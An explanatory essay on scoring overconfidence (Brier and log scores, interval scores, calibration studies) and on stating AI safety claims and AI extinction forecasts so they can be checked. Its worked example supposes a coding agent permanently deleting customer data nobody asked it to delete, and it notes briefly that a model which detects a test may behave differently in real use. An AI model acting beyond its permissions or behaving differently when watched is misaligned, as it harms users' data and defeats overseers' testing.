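# Measuring and correcting overconfidence among AI developers and safety researchers

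## What overconfidence is and how it is scored

Overconfidence is being more certain than the facts support. Psychologists have measured it in laboratories since at least the 1950s, and weather forecasters were interested in it earlier. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review written for the US defence research agency, goes back to a 1906 proposal by the government astronomer of Western Australia that every forecast include a number for how sure the forecaster was. Most research since then has compared such numbers with what later happened.

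AI developers tell governments and customers how safe a system is, researchers predict how fast capabilities will grow, and both groups guess the results of experiments before running them. Other people act on these statements, often with no way to check the reasoning behind them, but over time they can check whether the stated confidence matches the outcomes.

Suppose a developer releases a chatbot and says it is 90% confident that no outside tester will get past the safeguards within thirty days. If a tester succeeds on day twelve, the prediction was wrong, but 90% may still have been the right level of confidence, since one in ten such predictions should fail. If no tester succeeds, the developer may still have been overconfident, because the safeguards could also have held if the right figure was 60%. The same holds for a critic who is 90% confident that the safeguards will fail. Judging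 stated confidence requires many predictions, a rule for scoring them, and a clear idea of which error the score should detect.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Overconfidence can mean three different errors, which Moore and Healy (2008) distinguished and measured side by side in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. Overestimation is thinking one's performance, ability or chance of success is better than it is, as when a student believes that five of ten quiz answers were right but only three were. Overplacement is overrating oneself relative to others. Overprecision is being too certain that one's estimate is right, and it usually shows in ranges that are too narrow. Moore and Healy found that roughly 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement, and that researchers routinely assumed all three had the same causes.

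The definitions become exact if one pictures a person's belief about a score as a spread of probabilities over all the possible scores. Overestimation means that the average of this spread lies above the true score. Overprecision means that the spread is narrower than the person's actual errors warrant. For overplacement, Moore and Healy take the lead a person expects to have over someone else and subtract the real lead:

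overplacement = (expected own score − expected score of the other) − (own score − score of the other)

The subtraction matters because some people really are better than others and are not wrong to believe it. A developer that expects its safeguards to block 99% of attacks, when they block 90%, overestimates its system. If it also wrongly believes that they block more than a rival's do, it overplaces itself. If it puts the figure between 98.5% and 99.5%, it is overprecise. A critic who is sure that the safeguards block between 40% and 50% is also overprecise, even though the critic underestimates them.

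Directional bias is a separate problem, in which errors fall mostly on one side. Overestimation is a directional error about oneself or one's own system, but many directional errors are about other things, such as expecting a whole field to move more slowly than it does. Neither directional bias nor overprecision implies the other. Suppose a researcher forecasts ten benchmark results with a range ten points wide for each, and six results fall outside their ranges. If all six land above the range, the forecasts are too low and the researcher should shift them upwards. If three land above and three below, the centre is about right and the ranges need widening.

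Statisticians can estimate the two errors separately from a set of stated probabilities. *Calibration of Probabilities* already described a model of this type, and *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) applied one to 300 novices who judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. The model works in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

log-odds of the true frequency = slope × log-odds of the stated probability + shift

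Perfect calibration means a slope of 1 and a shift of 0. A slope below 1 means people state probabilities too close to 0 or 1. A shift away from 0 means their probabilities are too high or too low across the whole scale. The novices began with slopes of about 0.28 and shifts of about 0.1, so nearly all of their error was overconfidence, with very little bias towards either answer. With a slope of 0.285 and a shift of 0.07, a stated 95% corresponds to a true frequency of about 71%, and a stated 5% to about 32%.

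Overestimation and overprecision are harder to separate in yes-or-no claims. Moore and Healy point out that a person who is too sure they correctly answered "absinthe is a liqueur" both overestimates their own performance and holds an overprecise belief, and no analysis of that one answer can tell the two apart. About 74% of the studies of overestimation used questions of this type. The developer's 90% claim about its chatbot has the same form, so we can tell from a poor record on such claims that something is wrong, but not which error caused it. Numerical forecasts with ranges make the two errors easier to distinguish.

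### Scoring probabilities

A person is calibrated if their claims come true as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about 80% of the claims they give an 80% probability should come true. Suppose a team gives 20 claims a probability of 90% each, and 14 come true. If the team were calibrated, we would expect about 18. Bad luck could explain part of the gap, but if every claim really had a 90% chance and the claims were independent, the binomial distribution gives only about a 1% chance that 14 or fewer would come true.

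Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, argued that people who get no feedback on outcomes should expect to be well calibrated only over events they regard as independent. Twenty claims about one model that all rest on one set of tests may not be independent, and may fail together. In the extreme case, the claims form two blocks of ten, and those in each block are either all true or all false. Then 14 or fewer would come true 19% of the time even if the team's 90% confidence were right, so its result would be weak evidence against that figure. Even with independent claims, it takes far more than twenty to detect an error smaller than the team's.

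The most common single measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. (The original formula sums the squared differences for every possible answer, which doubles the score for a yes-or-no claim.) Each of the team's 14 true claims adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the six false ones adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 5.00, which divided by 20 gives a score of 0.25. A team that knew nothing and said 50% every time would also have scored 0.25. The team would have scored 0.21 if it had said 70% every time.

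The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty is the share of claims that came true times the share that did not, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the forecaster cannot change it. The other two terms require grouping the claims by stated probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its claims that came true, averaged over all claims. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's share of true claims and the overall share, averaged the same way, and it measures how well the forecaster tells likely claims from unlikely ones. Murphy called it "resolution", but forecasters also use that word for the settling of a question, so "discrimination" is clearer.

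| What the team says about 20 claims, 14 of them true | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 50% for all | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% for all | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% for ten (nine true), 50% for ten (five true) | 0.21 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.51 |

The top two rows tie on the Brier score because 90% and 50% are both 20 points from the share correct. Lichtenstein and colleagues complained that the summary measures of their day did not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Also reporting average confidence minus the share correct solves this problem, since the difference is +20 points for the team that says 90% and −20 for the team that says 50%.

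The bottom two rows show that calibration alone is of limited use. A team that says 70% about everything is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a regulator decide which claims to rely on. The team in the last row is equally well calibrated and also separates safer claims from riskier ones. Ability without calibration can be just as unhelpful. The novices in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* classified about 69% of the cells correctly, but their calibration error (about 0.065) was at least as large as the credit they earned for discrimination (0.05 to 0.06). Half of the cells were cancerous, so a novice who answered 50% every time would have scored about as well.

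The Brier score suits this use because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that a claim has probability p but reports r, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², which is lowest (best) when r equals p. Statisticians call such a scoring rule "proper". Moore and Healy paid their participants by a version of the Brier score, so participants could expect to earn the most by answering sincerely.

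The log score is also proper, and it penalizes confident errors more heavily. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A claim given 90% scores 0.11 if true and 2.30 if false, which puts the team that said 90% throughout behind the team that said 50%, as the table's last column shows. The two rules differ more at extreme probabilities. On a claim that turns out false, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the Brier score only from 0.98 to 0.998, while the log score rises from 4.6 to 6.9 and becomes infinite at 100%. For claims that a disaster will not happen, the difference between one chance in a hundred and one in a thousand may be the whole point, but it barely affects the Brier score. The drawback of the log score is that one bad miss can outweigh a long record.

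### Scoring ranges

Many forecasts are quantities, such as a date, a cost or a failure rate. The forecaster gives a range and a confidence level, and the simplest test is the hit rate, the share of ranges that contain the true value. Ranges stated at 90% should have a hit rate of 90%. But a forecaster can meet that standard by giving nine extremely wide ranges and one extremely narrow one.

The interval score removes the temptation by charging for width as well as for misses. For a range with confidence 1 − α, it is

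interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the range misses

and the second part is zero when the range contains the true value. Lower is again better. At 90% confidence α is 0.1, so each unit of a miss costs 20 units of width.

Suppose a team states, with 90% confidence, that between 2% and 6% of attacks will get through a new filter, and outside testers then measure 9%. The range is 4 points wide and misses by 3, so the score is 4 + 20 × 3 = 64, where lower is better. A more cautious colleague who had said 1% to 12% would score 11. Had the testers measured 5%, the narrow range would have scored better, 4 against 11. On average, the narrow range scores better as long as misses of this size happen less than about 12% of the time.

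### What people's ranges have shown

The early experiments mostly asked for ranges that should contain the truth 98% of the time. In the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, between 20% and 50% of true values typically fell outside these ranges, instead of 2%. The best-known work was an unpublished 1969 paper by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, who tested Harvard business students with some training in decision analysis. In one group, 46% of the true values fell outside the 98% ranges. The researchers asked another group for ranges so wide that only 0.2% of true values should fall outside, and 40% did. The students had hardly adjusted their ranges to the level of confidence requested.

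More data did not necessarily help. In a 1973 study by T. A. Brown, 31 people forecast 14 quantities with the historical figures in front of them. For the US consumer price index in December 1970, for example, they saw every quarterly value from March 1962 to June 1970. Across the 14 questions, 42% of the outcomes fell outside their 98% ranges. For 11 of the questions, a range from the lowest to the highest value shown would have contained the outcome.

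Some experts do much better. Murphy and Robert Winkler asked weather forecasters for ranges that should contain the next day's high temperature 75% of the time. The ranges contained it 73% of the time in one experiment and 79% in another. But when Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein tested 28 weather forecasters on temperature and rainfall up to five days ahead, about 30% of outcomes fell outside the 98% ranges that Lichtenstein and colleagues reconstructed from the group's answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues could not tell whether the better results came from training, experience, special instructions or the particular quantities.

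McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, compared experts with novices by putting the same 40 questions to 43 information technology (IT) professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Half of the questions were about the IT industry and half about the university, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. This meant that differences in age or education between the groups could not be mistaken for effects of expertise. They asked for 90% ranges and told the students to expect about four misses in 40. When the answer was a percentage, experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' ranges 41%. For questions about quantities, the figures were 43% and 36%.

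The midpoints of the experts' ranges were closer to the truth, which should have raised their hit rate, but on the percentage questions their ranges were also narrower, and the two effects nearly cancelled. Earlier studies that McKenzie and colleagues summarise are consistent with this. Managers in advertising, petroleum and finance gave 90% and 95% ranges that contained the true value 40% to 60% of the time. Professional currency forecasters predicted the direction of exchange rates better than well-informed amateurs, but both groups' 90% ranges had hit rates between 40% and 56%. Auditors came close, with a 93% hit rate for 98% ranges, but only after detailed training from the experimenters.

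Listeners do not seem to allow for this. In a second experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, 136 students predicted how the two groups had done on the percentage questions. Their guess of 48% for the novices was close, but their guess of about 75% for the experts was too high. Anyone who trusts a 90% range just because a specialist gave it is making the same mistake. Whether AI researchers' ranges in surveys are any more accurate has to be tested separately.

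The Rasmussen report, a $3 million US study of nuclear power safety, assumed a distribution of failure rates at each level of its analysis, with limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that if people set such limits too narrowly at every level, the errors would compound instead of cancelling, and the expected loss from nuclear accidents could be enormous.

### The hard-easy effect

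Overconfidence grows with the difficulty of the task, and on easy tasks it often turns into underconfidence. Across 16 experiments on two-choice questions, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that the share of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People lowered their confidence on harder tests, but not by enough. On one nearly impossible task, telling European children's drawings from Asian children's, people got 53% of answers right, and their stated confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

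Moore and Healy's experiment shows how the three kinds of overconfidence vary with difficulty. Each of 82 participants took 18 ten-question quizzes, which were easy, medium or hard. Before and after each quiz, they gave a probability for every possible score, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. On hard quizzes they overestimated their scores, averaging 0.71 correct answers and believing they had 1.50, but placed themselves 1.36 points too low relative to the other person. On easy quizzes they underestimated their scores, averaging 8.86 and believing they had 8.64, but overplaced themselves by 0.48 points. Their estimates of their own scores did not steadily improve over 18 rounds of feedback.

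Overprecision persisted at every level of difficulty. On average, participants were 90.5% confident in their ranges, but the ranges contained the true score 73.1% of the time. The hit rate was lowest, at 55.1%, before the quiz, when participants knew least. Someone who forecasts how a system will behave before anyone has tested it is in the same position.

### Is some of it an artefact?

Several researchers have argued that part of the measured overconfidence comes from the arithmetic or the questions rather than the people. According to Moore and Healy's summary, Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu argued in 1994 that people's estimates of their own performance drift towards the middle because they know it only imperfectly, so people will overestimate how they did on a hard test even if they are not vain.

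Moore and Healy built their theory on the same idea. Suppose a person expects five right answers out of ten, takes a hard quiz and gets one. If the person gives 80% weight to an accurate but uncertain impression of how it went and 20% to the earlier expectation, the estimate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. The person knows less about how other people did and might weight the two equally, which gives an estimate of 3 for them. The person is reasoning sensibly, but still overestimates their own score and underplaces themselves relative to others.

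Language models offer an unusual test of this account because wounded pride is unlikely to explain their errors. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) examined 11 models, the newest from 2025. Average confidence was 88%, but only 79% of answers were correct. The models were overconfident mainly on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. The researchers also built a test in which only the difficulty varies. The model estimates a person's age at death and gives the probability that its estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and official life tables supply the correct probability. For the one-year margin, the models put the probability at 34.2%, when it was actually 9.6%. The effect of difficulty was much weaker in the five "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, than in the six ordinary chat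 models. Each extra point of difficulty added about 0.17 points of overconfidence in the reasoning models and 0.73 in the chat models. These results show that the hard-easy effect can arise without human motives.

Noise is a weaker explanation for the low hit rates of ranges. If a forecaster's 90% ranges are the right width on average, but a random half are 50% too narrow and the rest 50% too wide, the hit rate with normally distributed errors falls from 90% to about 79%, still far above 44%. Moore and Healy concede that their theory does little to explain why overprecision occurs, and their participants showed it on both easy and hard quizzes.

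If claims made with 90% confidence come true 70% of the time, whether the cause is noise or vanity makes little difference to someone who has to rely on them. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy, because appeals to humility don't reduce noise. It also matters when comparing teams, because a team that takes on harder questions will look more overconfident than a team with equally good judgement that takes on easier ones.

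Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues raised a different doubt in 1991, that experimenters may pick misleading questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues had already warned of "deceptive" items, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, which most people will get wrong with confidence. When researchers draw questions at random from a familiar class, overconfidence falls. People can also be better calibrated about real events than about trivia. Before President Nixon's visits to China and Russia, 150 Israeli students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes, and their 1,921 answers were very close to perfectly calibrated, except at the extremes and for a dip at 70%. Moore and Healy reply that a random draw includes easy questions, which produce underconfidence and lower the average, so the lower figure does not show that people judge hard questions well. The concern about selection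 still applies to AI, because a critic who collects a laboratory's failed assurances and a laboratory that lists its successful ones are both choosing cases after learning how they turned out.

The wording of the question also changes the result. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, by Mandelkern and a co-author, cites a study in which 80% ranges contained the truth 39% of the time when people gave a range directly, and 57% when they gave the lower and upper limits as separate judgements. An experiment in the 1976 review shows a larger difference. People who named the limits of 98% ranges were surprised 34% of the time, against 5% for people who instead gave probabilities for fixed values, such as the chance that Canada had more than 25 million inhabitants. Peter Juslin and colleagues trace part of the problem to limits on memory. Moore and Healy avoided that difficulty by having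 participants assign a probability to every possible score, and still found hit rates below the stated confidence. They read the literature as showing that changes of format make overprecision larger or smaller but never reverse it. The amount of overprecision a study finds, including a hit rate of 44%, therefore depends partly on how it asks its questions.

Mandelkern and a co-author go further and defend narrow ranges as reasonable because people value informative answers. A dinner guest's promise to arrive "between 5 and 8" is accurate but unhelpful. McKenzie and colleagues make a related point about experts, whose narrow ranges can be more useful than wider ranges that contain the true value more often. One reader of the essay replied that people don't have to use 90% ranges in daily life, but should widen their range when someone asks for 90%. For safety claims, the reader's argument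 is stronger. A developer that prefers a narrow range can give a 50% range and label it as one. Labeling the same range 90% would misstate the risk to anyone relying on it.

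## Stating a safety claim so that it can be scored

A Brier score or a hit rate requires claims that somebody can later mark true or false, and most public statements about AI safety don't qualify. Suppose a company announces that its coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software for a user, poses a "low" risk of "serious damage". If a customer loses a day's work, the company can say that the damage wasn't serious, and if ten customers lose their databases, it can say that ten is a low number. A critic who warns that such agents will "soon cause a disaster" can likewise reinterpret "soon" and "disaster". The psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed early on that expert forecasters were often too vague to be held to account. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes his remedy, which was to tie each forecast to an objective measure and set a deadline.

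### Rewriting a vague claim

The company should first replace "serious damage" with an event that leaves a trace, such as the agent permanently deleting customer data that the user had not asked it to delete. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what outcomes could be "similarly bad" to extinction, and splits risk into a hazard, the things exposed to it and their vulnerability. For the coding agent, the hazard is a deletion command nobody asked for, the exposure is the data the agent can reach, and the vulnerability is the chance that no backup exists. A company with good backups could truthfully report no permanent loss while its agent issued such commands every day. The claim should therefore name the loss if it is about harm to customers, or the command if it is about the agent's behaviour.

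A scorable safety claim also specifies the system and the conditions. The system includes the model's version, tools, permissions and safeguards, because an agent that needs approval to delete files may behave quite differently from the same model without that check. The conditions include who uses the agent, with which settings, and whether the claim covers deliberate attacks.

The claim also needs a time period, because the chance that something happens at least once grows over time. A steady 3% chance every 90 days comes to about 12% over a year. Pinker (2026) points out in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that the blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three without giving dates.

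The claim should also name an observer who will check the outcome, preferably one with nothing to gain from the answer, and state what the observer can see. If the agent deletes one customer's data and an auditor inspects a random tenth of all sessions, the auditor will miss the deletion nine times out of ten.

The resolution rule settles doubtful cases in advance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts gave a median 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because the models had already been released. Without the words "initial public release" in the rule, forecasters could have disagreed about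 whether it counted.

Anyone who repeats a forecast should also repeat the question it answered. *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey* describes how the same panel's organisers asked what share of panellists in 2030 would describe AI progress as "rapid", then reported the answers as probabilities of rapid progress. Someone who gives rapid progress a 60% chance, and expects the panel to be nearly unanimous by 2030, could reasonably predict that 90% of panellists would describe progress that way. The organisers corrected the wording.

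With a number added, the company's claim might read:

> There is a 3% chance that, between 1 March and 29 May, version 2 of the agent, running with default permissions in paying customers' accounts, will permanently delete data that the user had not asked it to delete. Deletions caused by deliberate attacks count. The outside auditor will decide from the complete logs by 30 June whether this happened. Withdrawing the agent early does not cancel the claim.

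Without the last sentence, the company could withdraw the agent after an incident and strike the miss from its record.

One such claim is weak evidence about the company's judgement, since the period would pass without a deletion 85% of the time even if the true risk were 15%. The company should therefore also forecast near misses, which are more frequent. For example, it could give a 30% chance that the auditor finds at least one unrequested deletion command that a safeguard stopped, and an 80% range for the number of such commands per million sessions. The range is especially useful because a series of them can distinguish directional bias (estimates that are consistently too high or too low) from overprecision (ranges that are too narrow).

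A company can also forecast the same event with and without a planned safeguard. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a decision-maker learns little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular action would change that probability. Only the forecast for the option the company chooses can be checked against what happens, but the difference between the two forecasts shows how much protection the company expects from the safeguard.

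### Words and numbers

Many organisations would rather write "unlikely" than "3%", but people can agree on a phrase while disagreeing about the probability it describes. In 1951, US intelligence analysts described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, whose office produced the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65/35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

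Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes the same spread in a larger sample. More than 5,000 people took an online quiz that asked them to put numbers on 19 common phrases, and they gave widely different figures for the same phrase.

The US intelligence community now has a fixed scale. It appears in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that analysts usually call ICD 203:

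| Permitted terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely; probable | 55–80% |
| very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, a developer that calls serious misuse "unlikely" has allowed for a probability of up to 45%. The scale also stops at 1%, so none of its terms covers a probability of one in a thousand or one in a million. Many safety claims concern risks that small, and these need to be stated as numbers.

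A scale helps only if readers apply it. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested four formats on 924 people to see which best conveyed the ICD 203 ranges. Agreement improved substantially only when the range appeared in brackets beside the word. A table that readers could open separately did not have that effect, so a developer that insists on using words should print the number beside them every time.

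ODNI also bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Likelihood is how probable the event is, while confidence depends on the evidence behind that judgement. Someone who reads "We have high confidence that data loss is unlikely" may merge the two into something close to "it won't happen". It would be clearer to write, "We put the chance of data loss at 3%. Our confidence in this figure is low, because we have tested the agent only on small accounts."

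A range of probabilities has a similar drawback. A Brier score requires a single figure, so someone has to pick one from a range such as "between 1% and 20%", and the forecaster will be tempted to pick it after the outcome is known. It is better to give one figure for scoring and to state separately how far further evidence might move it.

Warnings, like assurances, need to be stated so that they can be scored. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of a disastrous and permanent loss of human control over AI soon. Someone who puts that risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 40% could both agree with the statement, and it includes no date for scoring either estimate.

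ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, and vague wording is an easy way to avoid them.

### What a clean test supports

Developers often base their numbers on tests. Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get the agent to delete forbidden data, and all of them fail. If each attempt really had a 1% chance of success, and the attempts were independent, a clean run would still happen 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9% of the time. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1%. For n clean tests the formula is

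upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million. A single success in the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

If the true rate were above the bound, a clean run would have been surprising. This does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%, because that probability also depends on what one believed before the tests. After 300 clean tests, someone who initially considered every success rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible should give only even odds that the next 300 will also be clean.

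The bound also applies to a single attempt, but the company's claim covers 90 days of use. At a success rate of 0.1%, attackers who make 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To turn a test result into a forecast, the company must therefore estimate how many attempts to expect in those 90 days.

All of this holds only for cases like those in the test, and attackers look for cases that testers did not think of. If the 300 attempts are variations on 30 ideas, they may provide little more evidence than 30 tests, for which the bound is nearly 10%. A developer that fixes each failure and then reports a clean run on the same 300 attempts has no valid bound, because it has fitted the system to the test. The inference is weaker still if the model detects signs of a test, because it may behave differently in real use.

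### When the argument itself may be wrong

For very rare harms nobody can run enough tests, so developers argue from theory, from models of how an accident might happen, or from the system's lack of some necessary skill. Such an argument can produce a very small number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a reader should not simply adopt it. The number is the probability of the harm if the argument is sound, and the reader also has to allow for the chance that it isn't:

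risk = (risk if sound × chance sound) + (risk if flawed × chance flawed)

Suppose an argument gives a risk of one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1%. The total risk is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the stated figure. Almost all of this risk comes from the second term, so refining the one-in-a-million estimate would barely change the total.

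A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Journals retract papers only for serious flaws that somebody notices, so the true rate of flaws is probably higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription.

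Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the calculation from errors in the model, which describes the particular case, and errors in the theory behind the model. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. When Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, the error was in the theory of the day, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.

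A safety review for a particle collider at Brookhaven shows how quickly small chances of error add up. Physicists had put the yearly risk of creating a particle that could convert the Earth into "strange matter" at less than two in a billion. If each of the roughly 30 steps in their argument had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

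The argument did contain an error. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and the Moon had survived natural collisions of the same kind, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this. Their revised estimate of the risk was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so the error did no harm, but the people who approved the collider could not have known that.

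When an argument puts a risk at one in a million, a flaw in it probably means that the true risk is higher, because almost any alternative figure is higher. If the argument gives 40%, a flaw may just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, and for such moderate figures the correction hardly matters. For extreme warnings, the correction lowers the estimate. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, has put the chance of AI catastrophe at 99.99%. A reader who sees a 10% chance that the reasoning is flawed, and would put the risk at 20% if it were, should arrive at about 92%.

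The weakest input is the risk of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to give it, so they work backwards from an acceptable level of risk. For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, they assumed a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a one in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed. The risk of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and whoever wants to proceed should give a reason for believing that it is. An AI developer can do the same calculation with its own limit.

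Independent arguments reduce the problem. If a second argument also has a 1% chance of being flawed, and its flaws are unrelated to those of the first, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. In the example above, the total risk then falls from one in 10,000 to about two in a million. CERN's physicists had three arguments: black holes should evaporate; if they did not, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, so natural ones would be detectable by the damage they did; and if that failed too, the survival of dense stars would limit how fast a black hole could grow. The same arithmetic applies to a safety case, the structured argument with evidence that some developers now write for their models. Two arguments that both assume an AI system behaves honestly under test are not independent.

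### Claims that nobody can score in time

A precise claim is not always scorable. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 forecasters and AI specialists for the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as either extinction or a human population that stays below one million for at least a million years. The group more worried about AI gave 20% and the sceptical group gave 0.12%, but no one alive today will learn which was closer.

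Even a deadline within our lifetimes does very little to make an extinction forecast easier to score. Suppose one researcher gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. If humanity survives the decade, someone who had found the two equally credible should still give the first researcher's figure 47% credence. Survival is also the only result that anyone could record, so the lowest forecast would always score best.

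People began arguing publicly about this problem in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". The statement specifies both a harm and a period, which most warnings don't, but ">10%" covers both 11% and 90%.

Critics objected mainly that the number drew its authority from the speaker rather than from evidence. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that journalists and the public hear a percentage from a senior researcher as an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Epidemiologists who gave figures during the COVID pandemic could compare it with earlier outbreaks. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls the figure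 "a hunch with a percent sign" that rests on the speaker's reputation, and adds that averaging many hunches only produces another hunch. Some people who give such numbers agree that they are guesses. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has given 10% to 20%, and told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports.

Valentine (2026) argues in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that listeners expect a stated probability to come from a known procedure, because most probabilities they meet do, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving an operation. If a financial adviser put a client's chance of ruin at 0.05% and later admitted to guessing, the client would have reason to feel misled, even if the guess was sincere. Valentine thinks the usual defence, that a probability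 only reports the speaker's own degree of belief, overlooks this expectation.

Defenders have a stronger reply, that people who refuse to give a number are still making a judgement. Valentine considers the alternative of declining to estimate and saying that the risk is still high enough to be the most important policy priority. That statement contains an estimate the listener can't see or challenge. Gold likewise accepts that AI poses "serious risks", but a reader cannot tell whether "serious" means one in ten or one in ten thousand. People also need at least a rough figure to decide what to do. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) is unsure how much to worry but would still help a new safety institute, because lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The 0.1% is a guess, but a sceptic can replace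 it with another figure because it is explicit.

Critics rightly say that the number has no track record behind it, but the alternatives have none either, as its defenders point out. Valentine's fullest suggestion, which serves both sides, is for the speaker to say that no good model exists and that researchers disagree about basic assumptions before giving the number. Valentine expects that people quoting the number will often leave out the caveat. Shendruk's article misreports even Hubinger's plain estimate, giving its deadline as 2030 instead of a decade away.

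Other estimates of AI catastrophe published in 2026 refer to different events, which makes them look highly inconsistent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current practice continued. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the severity scale from MIT FutureTech also allows for outcomes such as a total surveillance state. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a far higher threshold, the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, or about 800 million people today. The panel's overall medians appear in the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which also introduces forecasts made by AI models.

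| Event | Period | Source | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | by the end of 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 62% |
| Catastrophic outcome from a particular AI risk (such as 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses) | 2025–2030 | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
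| AI-caused death of over 10% of humanity within five years | by 2030; by 2050; by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 0.3%; 2%; 5% |
| AI kills all humans | within a decade of September 2026 | Hubinger | above 10% |

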